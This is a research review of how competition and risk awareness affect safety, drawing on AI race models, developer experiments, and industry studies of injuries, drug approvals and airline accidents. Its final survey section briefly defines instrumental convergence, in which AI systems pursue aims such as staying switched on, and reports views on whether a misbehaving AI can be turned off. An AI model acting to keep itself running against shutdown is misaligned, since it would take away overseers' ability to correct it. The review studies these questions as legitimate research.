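More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is always true when capabilities are all public or all unknown. Han and colleagues find that adding teams widens the range of risks in which unsafe behavior spreads and does harm, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that cuts corners and wins.

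*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies. Each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed, which raises both speed and the risk of disaster. Past a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

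Adding competitors can sometimes reduce risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Polborn (2025) found that going from one competitor to two creates the danger and that further competitors reduce recklessness. In Gan's model, if each added company brings its own hazard, companies may slow down individually as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case he tested, up to five companies.

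How competitors are connected also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the teams from the SAFE and UNSAFE game on different networks. When every team had four neighbours, the outcome hardly changed. When a few teams had very many connections and most had few, unsafe play became much less common. If developers copy one another, influencing a few prominent ones might therefore shift the rest.

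Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can make companies deploy too early, but that competition can also slow them down, because they may wait to learn from a rival's experiments.

### The size of the risk

Awareness of risk strengthens safeguards only if a developer that learns of a larger danger has a reason to slow down, as it does in some models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, examines two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety advances steadily whatever they do, and a disaster is possible only while the leading company's capability exceeds the level of safety.

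Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both advance in step with safety. If racing carries a constant disaster risk below 5% a year, both do better by racing. Above 5%, both do better if they both stay in step with safety. In the full model, low risk leads to a permanent race, and high risk rules one out. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist, so the companies may get stuck in a race that both would like to leave.

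*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result. The players in its model deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Waiting has no value to them because they fear coming second, and because a catastrophe would harm both the winner and the loser, neither has a reason to prefer second place.

These models differ in whether a company's restraint changes the danger it faces. In the pacing model, a rival can see a pause and match it, so pausing can lower the risk for both. If the rival will deploy regardless, a company that holds back gives up the prize without becoming safer, and learning that the risk is twice as high does not change its decision.

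The models also disagree about whether one company can get others to slow down by doing so first. UChicago News reports that rivals in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues should slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model with three companies, when one slows down slightly, the others do too only if the prize is worth more than three times each company's remaining value. If it is worth less, they speed up. In his baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that value.

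### Openness

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities usually raises the danger, but Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A company that can conceal its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to hold back. The models differ in how companies can use what they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level once, so a team that sees a close rival can only cut safety to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other's moves, so they can threaten to resume the race.

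How quickly companies learn that a rival has stopped can also affect whether they stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop for good but learn of each other's decision only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes, even though neither would if it could see the other stop at once. A shorter delay doesn't always help, because a company that is only moderately sure its rival is rational may wait for proof that the rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops first.

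Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. The companies then advance together, so none can gain a lead, and each one's research raises the danger for all in the same way. This removes both the contest and the shared-hazard problem, and the companies slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. What they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model.

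### Whether safety costs speed

All these arguments depend on some conflict between safety and speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's safety is subtracted directly from its score, while in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety and speed compete for the same resources. The models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh don't let companies choose their safety effort, so companies become safer by going slower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the idea that racing increases risk a central assumption and cites earlier authors who argued for it.

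The assumption is reasonable for some safeguards, such as a longer period of testing before release. It is weaker for work that also makes a product more useful, such as stopping a model from stating made-up facts. Han and colleagues concede that unsafe behaviour might lengthen the race if it is detected, a possibility their model ignores.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk of disaster depends partly on μ, the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins the race. Halving how much safety slows a team is equivalent to doubling μ. For two teams with an enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the average risk from 67% to 42% when capabilities are public, and from 50% to zero when nobody knows them. In this model, safeguards that slow development less would therefore reduce the risk considerably.

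In the SAFE and UNSAFE game, a safeguard that takes almost no time may still lose out, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. If cutting corners makes a team only 1% faster, unsafe play still spreads and does harm whenever the chance of a setback is between about 1% and 67%. With no gain in speed, SAFE and UNSAFE teams finish together and share the prize, so any serious chance of a setback favours safe play. Races where the winner takes everything may be rare, however.

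### Assumed prizes and probabilities

An article on the website Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, because competitors rapidly copy AI knowledge and AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. If that is right, the prize for finishing first is smaller or less durable than race models usually assume, and their results would change considerably. When Gan made a head start half as decisive, the three racing companies cut their capability research from 50% to 8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 49%.

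The models therefore can't establish how fast real companies would go or how much safety they would give up. Enmity and μ are useful ideas, but Armstrong and colleagues give no way to measure either in an actual company. Gan calls his calibration illustrative and says his inputs are not estimates of any company's abilities or of the real risk. Adding decimal places or scenarios doesn't fix this, because every scenario rests on the same assumptions about what companies want and how they respond.

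Choosing between these models requires evidence from outside them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well the safety measures that several leading developers share work in the long term. Researchers can at least test how people behave under the rules of a simplified race, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) did.

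## Controlled experiments on awareness and on racing

Experiments can also test the claim about awareness. Those that come closest to comparing developers who differ only in what they know are from computer security, where researchers have repeatedly asked programmers to write code that stores passwords. The participants were general software developers, and the products contained no AI. But password storage is a good test because the danger is well known, the remedy is standard and free, and anyone who reads the code can see whether the developer used it.

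The remedy is to store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is very hard to turn back into the original. Before scrambling, the program should add random characters, called a salt, so that two users with the same password get different hashes. It should also repeat the scrambling many times to slow down an attacker who has stolen the database and is guessing passwords.

### Asking for security

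Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration code for a university social network. They told ten students to store the passwords securely, and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, without mentioning security. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with ready-made code for secure storage, and the other half used JSF, where they had to write their own code or find a library.

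None of the ten unprompted students secured the passwords. Of the ten prompted students, seven hashed them, and four scored at least six out of seven, where six meant industry best practice.

Lack of knowledge explains little of the difference between the groups. In interviews afterwards, all five unprompted students who had used Spring could explain hashing in some depth. One of the four good scores went to a student who could not explain hashing or salting and had called Spring's ready-made code. In an earlier pilot, some participants knew how to secure their code but did not realize that the task called for it until they read the questions about password security in the closing survey. They then went back and secured it.

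Students in a laboratory may also think that security doesn't matter because no real users are at risk. Across this study and a follow-up with 20 more students, 15 of the 28 who had not secured the passwords said they would have done so for a real employer. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) tested that claim. The researchers posed as a start-up that had lost its developer, hired 43 freelancers online for €100 or €200, and asked only some of them for secure storage. They excluded one freelancer from the statistics for guessing that the job was a study.

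| Participants | Standard | Asked for secure storage | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Any hashing | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Students | At least 6 points out of 7 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Freelancers, first submission | Any hashing | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers, first submission | At least 6 points out of 7 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Naiakshina and colleagues counted any hashing as secure, and by that standard the request for security had a statistically significant effect on the freelancers. But five of the 13 prompted freelancers who passed had used MD5, a fast and long-outdated hash function, without a salt. By the stricter standard from the student study, five prompted freelancers passed compared with two unprompted ones, and chance could easily produce that difference in a sample this small. Asking for security clearly made more developers add a safeguard, but the evidence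 that it made more of them add a good one is much weaker.

Naiakshina's dissertation, *Don't Blame Developers!*, adds results for 36 company developers. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students did, but prompting still had a significant effect on them.

### Why prompted developers still failed

Some developers chose a method because they had used it before. One freelancer defended MD5 by saying it had never caused him any security issues, but developers get little sign that a password database has been stolen until somebody exploits it. Others misunderstood how to protect passwords. Eight freelancers used Base64, which only rewrites data in a different set of characters and can be reversed by anyone. Six used encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse. Almost all of them built the key from the website's name, and one of the six called his solution almost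 impossible to break.

The supposed start-up asked the 18 freelancers who had submitted code that stored passwords in plain text to make the storage secure. Twelve then hashed the passwords, but only four of them reached six points. The extra work took a median of about three hours, though one freelancer called it "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. Another asked for €20 more.

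Pay is the closest these studies come to testing commercial pressure. In the first round of submissions, 11 of 22 freelancers paid €200 hashed the passwords, compared with six of 20 paid €100. The difference is not significant, and with about ten people in each condition, Naiakshina and colleagues could detect only large effects. Pay had a clearer effect on whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned secure storage, 11 of 31 accepted at €100 and 14 of 20 at €200. When it did not, 12 of 18 accepted at €100. The freelancers seem to have expected more money for the extra work of security, so a client who asks for it on a small budget may have fewer developers to choose from.

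Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. They told some participants to store passwords securely, some to use an AI assistant, some to do both and some to do neither. Among the freelancers, the security instruction still significantly improved the code. Telling them to use AI as well did not weaken its effect, even though an assistant could have added the safeguard without being asked.

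The student results show that security advice can fail to change what a developer builds. One student, who had received no security instruction, did not adopt ChatGPT's recommendation to use bcrypt, a strong hashing method, but did adopt the other suggestions in the same answer. Two students who had received the instruction got the same recommendation but could not install bcrypt. They asked for something simpler and pasted in the weaker code ChatGPT gave them. Current assistants are far more capable than those of 2023 and 2024, and may now add the protection without being asked.

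### A plan, a warning or an order

Developers might also think of security unprompted if they had to plan before coding. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 developers to sketch code for storing a password. They told 61 of them to write a specification first, which is a description of how the code should behave. Those 61 averaged 1.03 out of seven points for security, against 0.47 for the rest. The gain is statistically significant but small. More than half of the specification group scored zero, and only two of the 138 developers reached six points.

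Even this small gain is uncertain. In the group that was not told to write a specification, 43 of 77 said they had written one anyway. When Hallett and colleagues compared everyone who reported writing a specification with everyone who did not, the difference was no longer significant. They suspect that some people wrote one only after being asked about it. Many participants also named sensible threats to stored passwords and then wrote code that did not protect against them.

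None of these treatments isolates risk awareness. A client who asks for secure storage reminds the developer of a danger but also makes the safeguard part of the job, which changes the developer's motivation. Several freelancers said that clients who want security should put it in the task description. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to describe a password theft to one group without asking them to do anything about it. An experiment by Gorski and colleagues, summarised by Naiakshina and colleagues, comes closer to isolating awareness. It added warnings to a programming library, and 73% of the developers who saw one improved their insecure code. But the warning included advice on the fix, so it also raised their ability.

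### Tools that show developers possible harms

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes three earlier tools meant to make AI developers aware of specific harms. AHA! uses language models to generate examples of how a planned system could hurt different groups of people. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles and sorts them. As a developer writes a prompt for an AI application, Farsight finds reports of similar past incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. All three produce ideas about harm, which the developer must still turn into a safeguard.

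RiskLens matches a new product against records of 2,034 past incidents, then suggests how a similar failure could occur and what might prevent it. Tang and colleagues tested it on 21 people with AI experience, mostly graduate students and researchers. Each participant chose or invented a product, diagrammed a plan for assessing its risks, used the tool, and revised the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness, feasibility and their own confidence.

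The study had no control group, as Tang and colleagues point out. Sessions lasted up to two hours, and people who spend that long thinking about a product's risks might prefer their second plan even if they hadn't used a tool. The participants also judged their own work, and nobody built anything. A separate test found that the tool's recommended incidents were more relevant than those from a simpler search in 86% of comparisons. GPT-4o made those judgements and had also labelled the tool's training data, although a human rater agreed with it in 43 of 50 sampled cases.

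In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) tried a simpler approach in an 80-minute university class. The database is a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did, and then held more than 400 incidents. Each student looked through ten of them and answered questions about one, such as who was responsible and who was hurt. Teams of four then found an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. In questionnaires, students said they better understood how common and severe AI harms are, and felt more urgency about designing safe systems and holding developers accountable.

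These results are changes in attitude, measured within three days, among students who had chosen a course on AI and society. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was small and took place at a single university. They also suggest that awareness could do more, because companies repeat one another's failures and they think a major cause is that practitioners don't know about earlier incidents. For example, Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled Black men as primates in 2021. But the same repetition could have occurred if Meta's engineers had known about Google's failure and had no reliable way to prevent it.

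RiskLens and the class exercise therefore support only the conclusion that people who look at examples of harm report thinking about harm more. Neither study followed participants to a finished product.

### A race between two players

There is less experimental evidence for the claim about commercial pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han turned the SAFE and UNSAFE game, which Han had helped to develop, into a task for paid participants. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed it. Each participant played a company racing one other company for technological supremacy.

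In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

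Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows expected earnings, in points, from a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both always play Safe | Each player, if both always play Unsafe | A player who makes one Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe |
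|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels, a pair that always plays Unsafe does far worse than a pair that always plays Safe. But a player can beat a rival who always plays Safe with a single Unsafe move, which carries only a 10% risk of a setback even at the 90% level.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had about an even chance of losing everything. The players knew this because the screen showed their current risk in every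 round.

The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, although one caption in the paper reverses the order. This comparison is less reliable than the planned one because the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were not significant.

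### What predicted unsafe play

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. A player whose rival had just played Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of playing Unsafe next (a coefficient of 0.863), equivalent to a 70% chance instead of 50%. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The reaction to the rival is the strongest result, but its size depends on the statistical model. In a fuller version of the model, the coefficient is 0.640 for a player who had just played Safe and was level with the rival. In the preregistered model, which also allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), just short of the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs.

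The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe play by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). This result is not significant if the model leaves out the player's opening move. When the player's own last move was Unsafe, the estimates instead link being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose Unsafe.

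The rules also give trailing players a reason to take risks that does not apply to real companies. Playing Unsafe earns more in every round whatever the rival does, and a player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback, so someone who is sure to lose should always play Unsafe. A company in second place can still suffer the consequences of releasing a dangerous product.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge the main limits. They found these patterns by exploring the data, and because each move depends on all earlier moves, the coefficients describe associations, not the effect of one move on the next. A setback harmed only the player who caused it, so the game contains no externality. Most importantly, every participant faced one rival under the same rules. Without a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less safe.

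Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier laboratory contests and report that people often take more risk when the winner gets a larger share of the prize or when their own chance of winning is low. The effect varies with the rules and the players' previous results. Few of these contests involved a repeated race in which risky moves increase both a player's speed and the accumulated danger.

### Knowledge and pressure in the same experiment

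The password studies and the race game are evidence against the idea that awareness is sufficient. Developers who could explain a safeguard left it out until someone asked for it, and players who could see their exact risk did not change their behaviour when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. The race game also offers weak evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking. Only the password studies bear on how well a safeguard works, because they measured code that people had written, whereas the game measured a choice between two labelled buttons.

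None of these experiments varied knowledge and pressure together. A new experiment could do so by asking several hundred developers to build the online shop's refund agent. It would warn half of them about the lying customer, without requesting any protection, and tell half of each group that a rival shop was launching its own agent the next day. The researchers would then attack every finished agent and count the wrongful refunds. The counts would show whether the warning reduces wrongful refunds, whether the rival's launch increases them, and whether the warning still works when there is a rival. A second version could make the customer bear the loss instead of the shop, to test whether developers protect outsiders as carefully as their employer.

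The results of such an experiment would still apply more to product teams than to frontier companies, where many people share a decision and months of work and billions of dollars can depend on it. Researchers cannot randomly assign rivals or deadlines to frontier companies, so they can only compare those that happened to face more pressure with those that faced less.

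## Statistical studies of deadlines and finances in other industries and AI start-ups

Such comparisons are easier in industries with long public records of harm. American regulators have counted workplace injuries, drug warnings and airline accidents for decades, using the same definitions for every firm. Researchers can match these counts to firms' finances or to deadlines and see whether harm rises with pressure. The hazards are well known in all three cases, so the studies mainly test the effect of commercial pressure rather than risk awareness. They also measure harm directly, so they can detect the effect of safeguards that pressure has weakened but not removed.

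### Injuries and profit forecasts

Stock analysts forecast the quarterly profits of listed companies, and investors can react badly to even a small miss. When eBay fell one cent per share short of the forecast for the last quarter of 2004, its share price dropped 22%. Managers of companies that are just short of a forecast therefore have a strong reason to raise profits slightly. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether more workers are hurt at companies in this position.

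One study of earnings pressure and workplace safety used injury reports that factories, warehouses and other workplaces sent to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration between 2002 and 2011. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the sample at more than 35,000 annual records from 868 firms. The researchers treated a firm as under pressure if it met the earnings forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents. The median workplace in these firms had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 in all the others. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the gap was between 5% and 15%. Their own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), puts it at roughly 12%.

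The comparison group included both firms that comfortably beat the forecast and firms that missed it, so the result is not simply that busy or failing firms have more injuries. But Caskey and Ozel inferred the pressure from how close profits were to the forecast. Some firms land within two cents of a forecast by luck, which would tend to make the measured difference in injuries smaller than the real one.

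Injuries at the firms under pressure rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and oversight. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so nobody can check how much of the cuts came from safety. The link between pressure and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where firms relied on government contracts, and in states with expensive injury insurance. The insurance result fits the economic theory that a company takes more care when it bears more of the loss.

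Caskey and Ozel think that managers under pressure overlook safety because a profit target is close and certain, while an injury seems remote and its costs come later. They recommend making managers more aware of the danger. But injury records would look the same if managers fully understood the danger and decided that meeting the target was worth it.

Later studies applied the same idea to other harms. One study, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, found that American firms released 15% more toxic substances when their profits were close to the forecast than when they were far from it. This pollution is more fully an externality than workplace injuries are, because the people living near a plant are neither its staff nor its customers.

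Attention from investors can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially if their internal governance is weak or their industry has few unions. Managers of these firms are also more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. The danger may therefore come more from having a precise target just within reach than from being watched by investors.

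### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for reviewing new drugs. It had to finish nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. The deadline is now six months for drugs that offer a major improvement, and since 1997 it has been ten months for most others.

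Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons.

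The FDA then found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said that many were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The ratio fell from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. These percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could change them a lot. If five of the 13 were wrongly counted, the 15% would become 9%.

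Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more years of data. They found that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and approvals fell sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. They also compared 337 drugs, controlling for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the second figure probably depends on a handful of cases.

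Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 figures, also rejected the 2012 analysis. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that it contains clear data errors and leaves out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. In their cleaned data, the link is neither robust nor statistically significant.

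One possible confounder is how difficult a drug is to assess, since reviewers may use all the time they have on a drug with unclear risks, and such a drug may well cause more trouble later even if nobody rushed. Calendar patterns help address this because they don't depend on how long a drug has been under review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, and the association is strongest for the most rushed drugs. December approvals were no more novel or complex than others.

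This makes it more likely that hurried reviews let some dangerous drugs through, although the size of the effect at the FDA's formal deadlines is still disputed. Even if the effect is real, the deadlines may still be justified, because they also get new treatments to patients sooner.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines pay for safety through maintenance, training, experienced crews and newer aircraft, and a poor year gives them a reason to spend less on all of these. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids confusing the effect of profits on accidents with the cost of the accidents.

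A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in Rose's data, went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (a coefficient of −0.969 with a standard error of 0.537), but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This is good evidence against the theory that the link exists only because some airlines have better managers, who are good at both profit and safety.

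The effect came mostly from smaller airlines. It was two to three times the average among airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, while Rose found no clear effect among the six largest. However, her accident data are also consistent with size making no difference. She suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may have supervised them more closely.

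Because accidents are rare, Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that end without serious injury or damage. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large ones, higher profits were associated with more reports. Profitable large airlines may have had more close calls, or they may just have reported more of them. Airlines reported almost no incidents on international flights, probably in part because the regulator had more trouble noticing when they failed to report a hazard abroad.

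Later work suggests that poorer airlines are not always more dangerous. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

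This resembles the injury study, where harm was also highest near a target, but it is hard to reconcile with Rose, whose model implies that an airline's worst years are its most dangerous. The conflict with Rose could arise because the two studies cover different periods or because they measure finances differently. Growth may be a separate problem. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found that accidents per departure had been rising since the government deregulated the industry in 1978, and worried that the industry was expanding faster than safety was improving. Rose had found no such rise up to 1986.

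### What AI start-ups gave up for their principles

The closest equivalent for AI is a survey of start-ups in *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022). It covers what firms say they did and has no data on harm. According to *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers contacted founders and executives at 4,593 firms with fewer than 500 employees. About 8% (some 370 firms) replied, and almost half of these had ten employees or fewer.

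Of the firms that replied, 58% had a set of ethical principles for AI. The survey also asked whether following them had ever required a sacrifice, such as discarding training data, dismissing an employee or turning down a sale, and 40% said no. If that is 40% of the firms with principles, about a third of all respondents had made a sacrifice for theirs.

These costs are a better sign of commitment than the principles, because a start-up gives up nothing by adopting a policy that never changes its decisions. But they are an imperfect sign, because a start-up that chose clean data from the beginning has nothing to discard and would look less committed than one that bought bad data and later deleted it.

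Bessen and colleagues found that start-ups were more likely to have principles if they shared data with large technology firms, had been affected by privacy regulation, or had raised money from institutional investors after the initial seed stage. Firms with a data-sharing partner or experience of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, were also more likely to take costly action. Institutional funding did not stand out for costly action, so it may help a firm write a policy without making the firm follow it.

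Commercial relationships may therefore strengthen safeguards. In *AI Startups and Ethics*, Impink (2024) suggests that a large firm has an interest in preventing bias in a partner start-up's AI because that bias could harm the firm. He also stresses that ethical action is expensive and that start-ups have no spare resources to pay for it. The published conference version, Bessen, Impink and Seamans' *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), warns that these costs may create a trade-off between competition in AI products and ethical production.

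The result for privacy law could support the part of the claim about awareness, since a company that has had to comply has learned about privacy risks. But the company also has reason to fear fines, and has probably gained some procedures and legal advice, so its motivation and ability have changed along with its awareness. Causation could also run the other way if careful start-ups are more willing to enter regulated markets or are more attractive to large partners.

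The low response rate is also a problem, because founders who care about ethics are probably more likely to answer questions about it. The survey came out in March 2022, before ChatGPT, and its examples concern training data, hiring and bias. A start-up's decision about deleting data then is weak evidence of how well a start-up today would protect a refund agent against fraud.

### How far the results carry over to AI

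| | Workplaces | New drugs | Airlines | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Quarterly profit forecast | Review deadline | Weak profits or a profit goal within reach | Launch dates, rivals, investors |
| Who is hurt | Employees | Patients | Passengers and crew | Users and outsiders |
| When the harm appears | Usually at once | After approval, as more people take the drug | At once, but rarely | At once or years later |
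| Standard measure of harm | Injuries per 100 employees | Warnings and withdrawals per drug | Accidents per million departures | None |

The drug studies offer the closest parallel to the last weeks before an AI launch. Carpenter and colleagues explain that the penalty for missing a deadline is certain, quick and easy to measure, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A frontier company's launch date creates the same imbalance, because people notice when a model is late, but almost nobody outside the company can tell whether its testers had enough time. Carpenter and colleagues also suspect that the deadline cuts into the final stage of review, when the FDA settles a drug's warnings and its plan for managing risks. AI developers who leave safeguards until the end of a project would face the same problem.

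The FDA was reviewing other companies' products under a deadline set by Congress, whereas an AI company usually sets its own launch date and can move it. AI developers may therefore find the pressure easier to resist, although they would lose more revenue than a regulator by waiting.

All three industries had an established safety regulator throughout the periods studied, so the studies measure how much pressure adds to harm when the law already requires a minimum of care. AI has no regulator with comparable experience or powers of inspection. If oversight explains why the largest airlines showed no clear effect, there is no reason to expect the same result at frontier AI companies just because they are large. Pressure could do more damage in AI than in these industries, but nobody can estimate how much more from their data.

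The lack of a standard measure of harm is a bigger obstacle to research. The AI Incident Database covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody knows how many times people used each system without trouble. A popular product from a famous company will collect more reports than an obscure one that fails more often. Rose had this problem with airline incidents, even though the regulator had defined them and the number of flights was known. A study that linked fast AI releases to more reported incidents might only be measuring publicity.

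The small number of frontier companies makes the problem worse. Rose's data covered about 980 accidents over 30 years, and her basic estimate was still borderline. A few companies with a few years of releases can't support that kind of analysis, especially for catastrophes that have never happened. Product teams are a more promising subject because there are thousands of them. Researchers could attack many companies' AI customer-service agents in the same way and see whether the ones launched just before the end of a quarter fail more often. That would provide the missing measure of harm, but it would not show what each team knew about the weaknesses at launch.

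## Surveys of what developers know, do and say about risk

Researchers have surveyed people who build or study AI about which dangers they know of, what they do about them, and whether they speak up at work. The answers depend on people's honesty and on who agrees to take part. But they cover what the people involved believed, which injury records and drug warnings leave out.

### Familiarity and concern

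Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract wrongly describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of it.)

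In Field's survey, people who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. With roughly a hundred respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to almost zero. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. That gap is also uncertain, because only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight and the 15% is about four of them.

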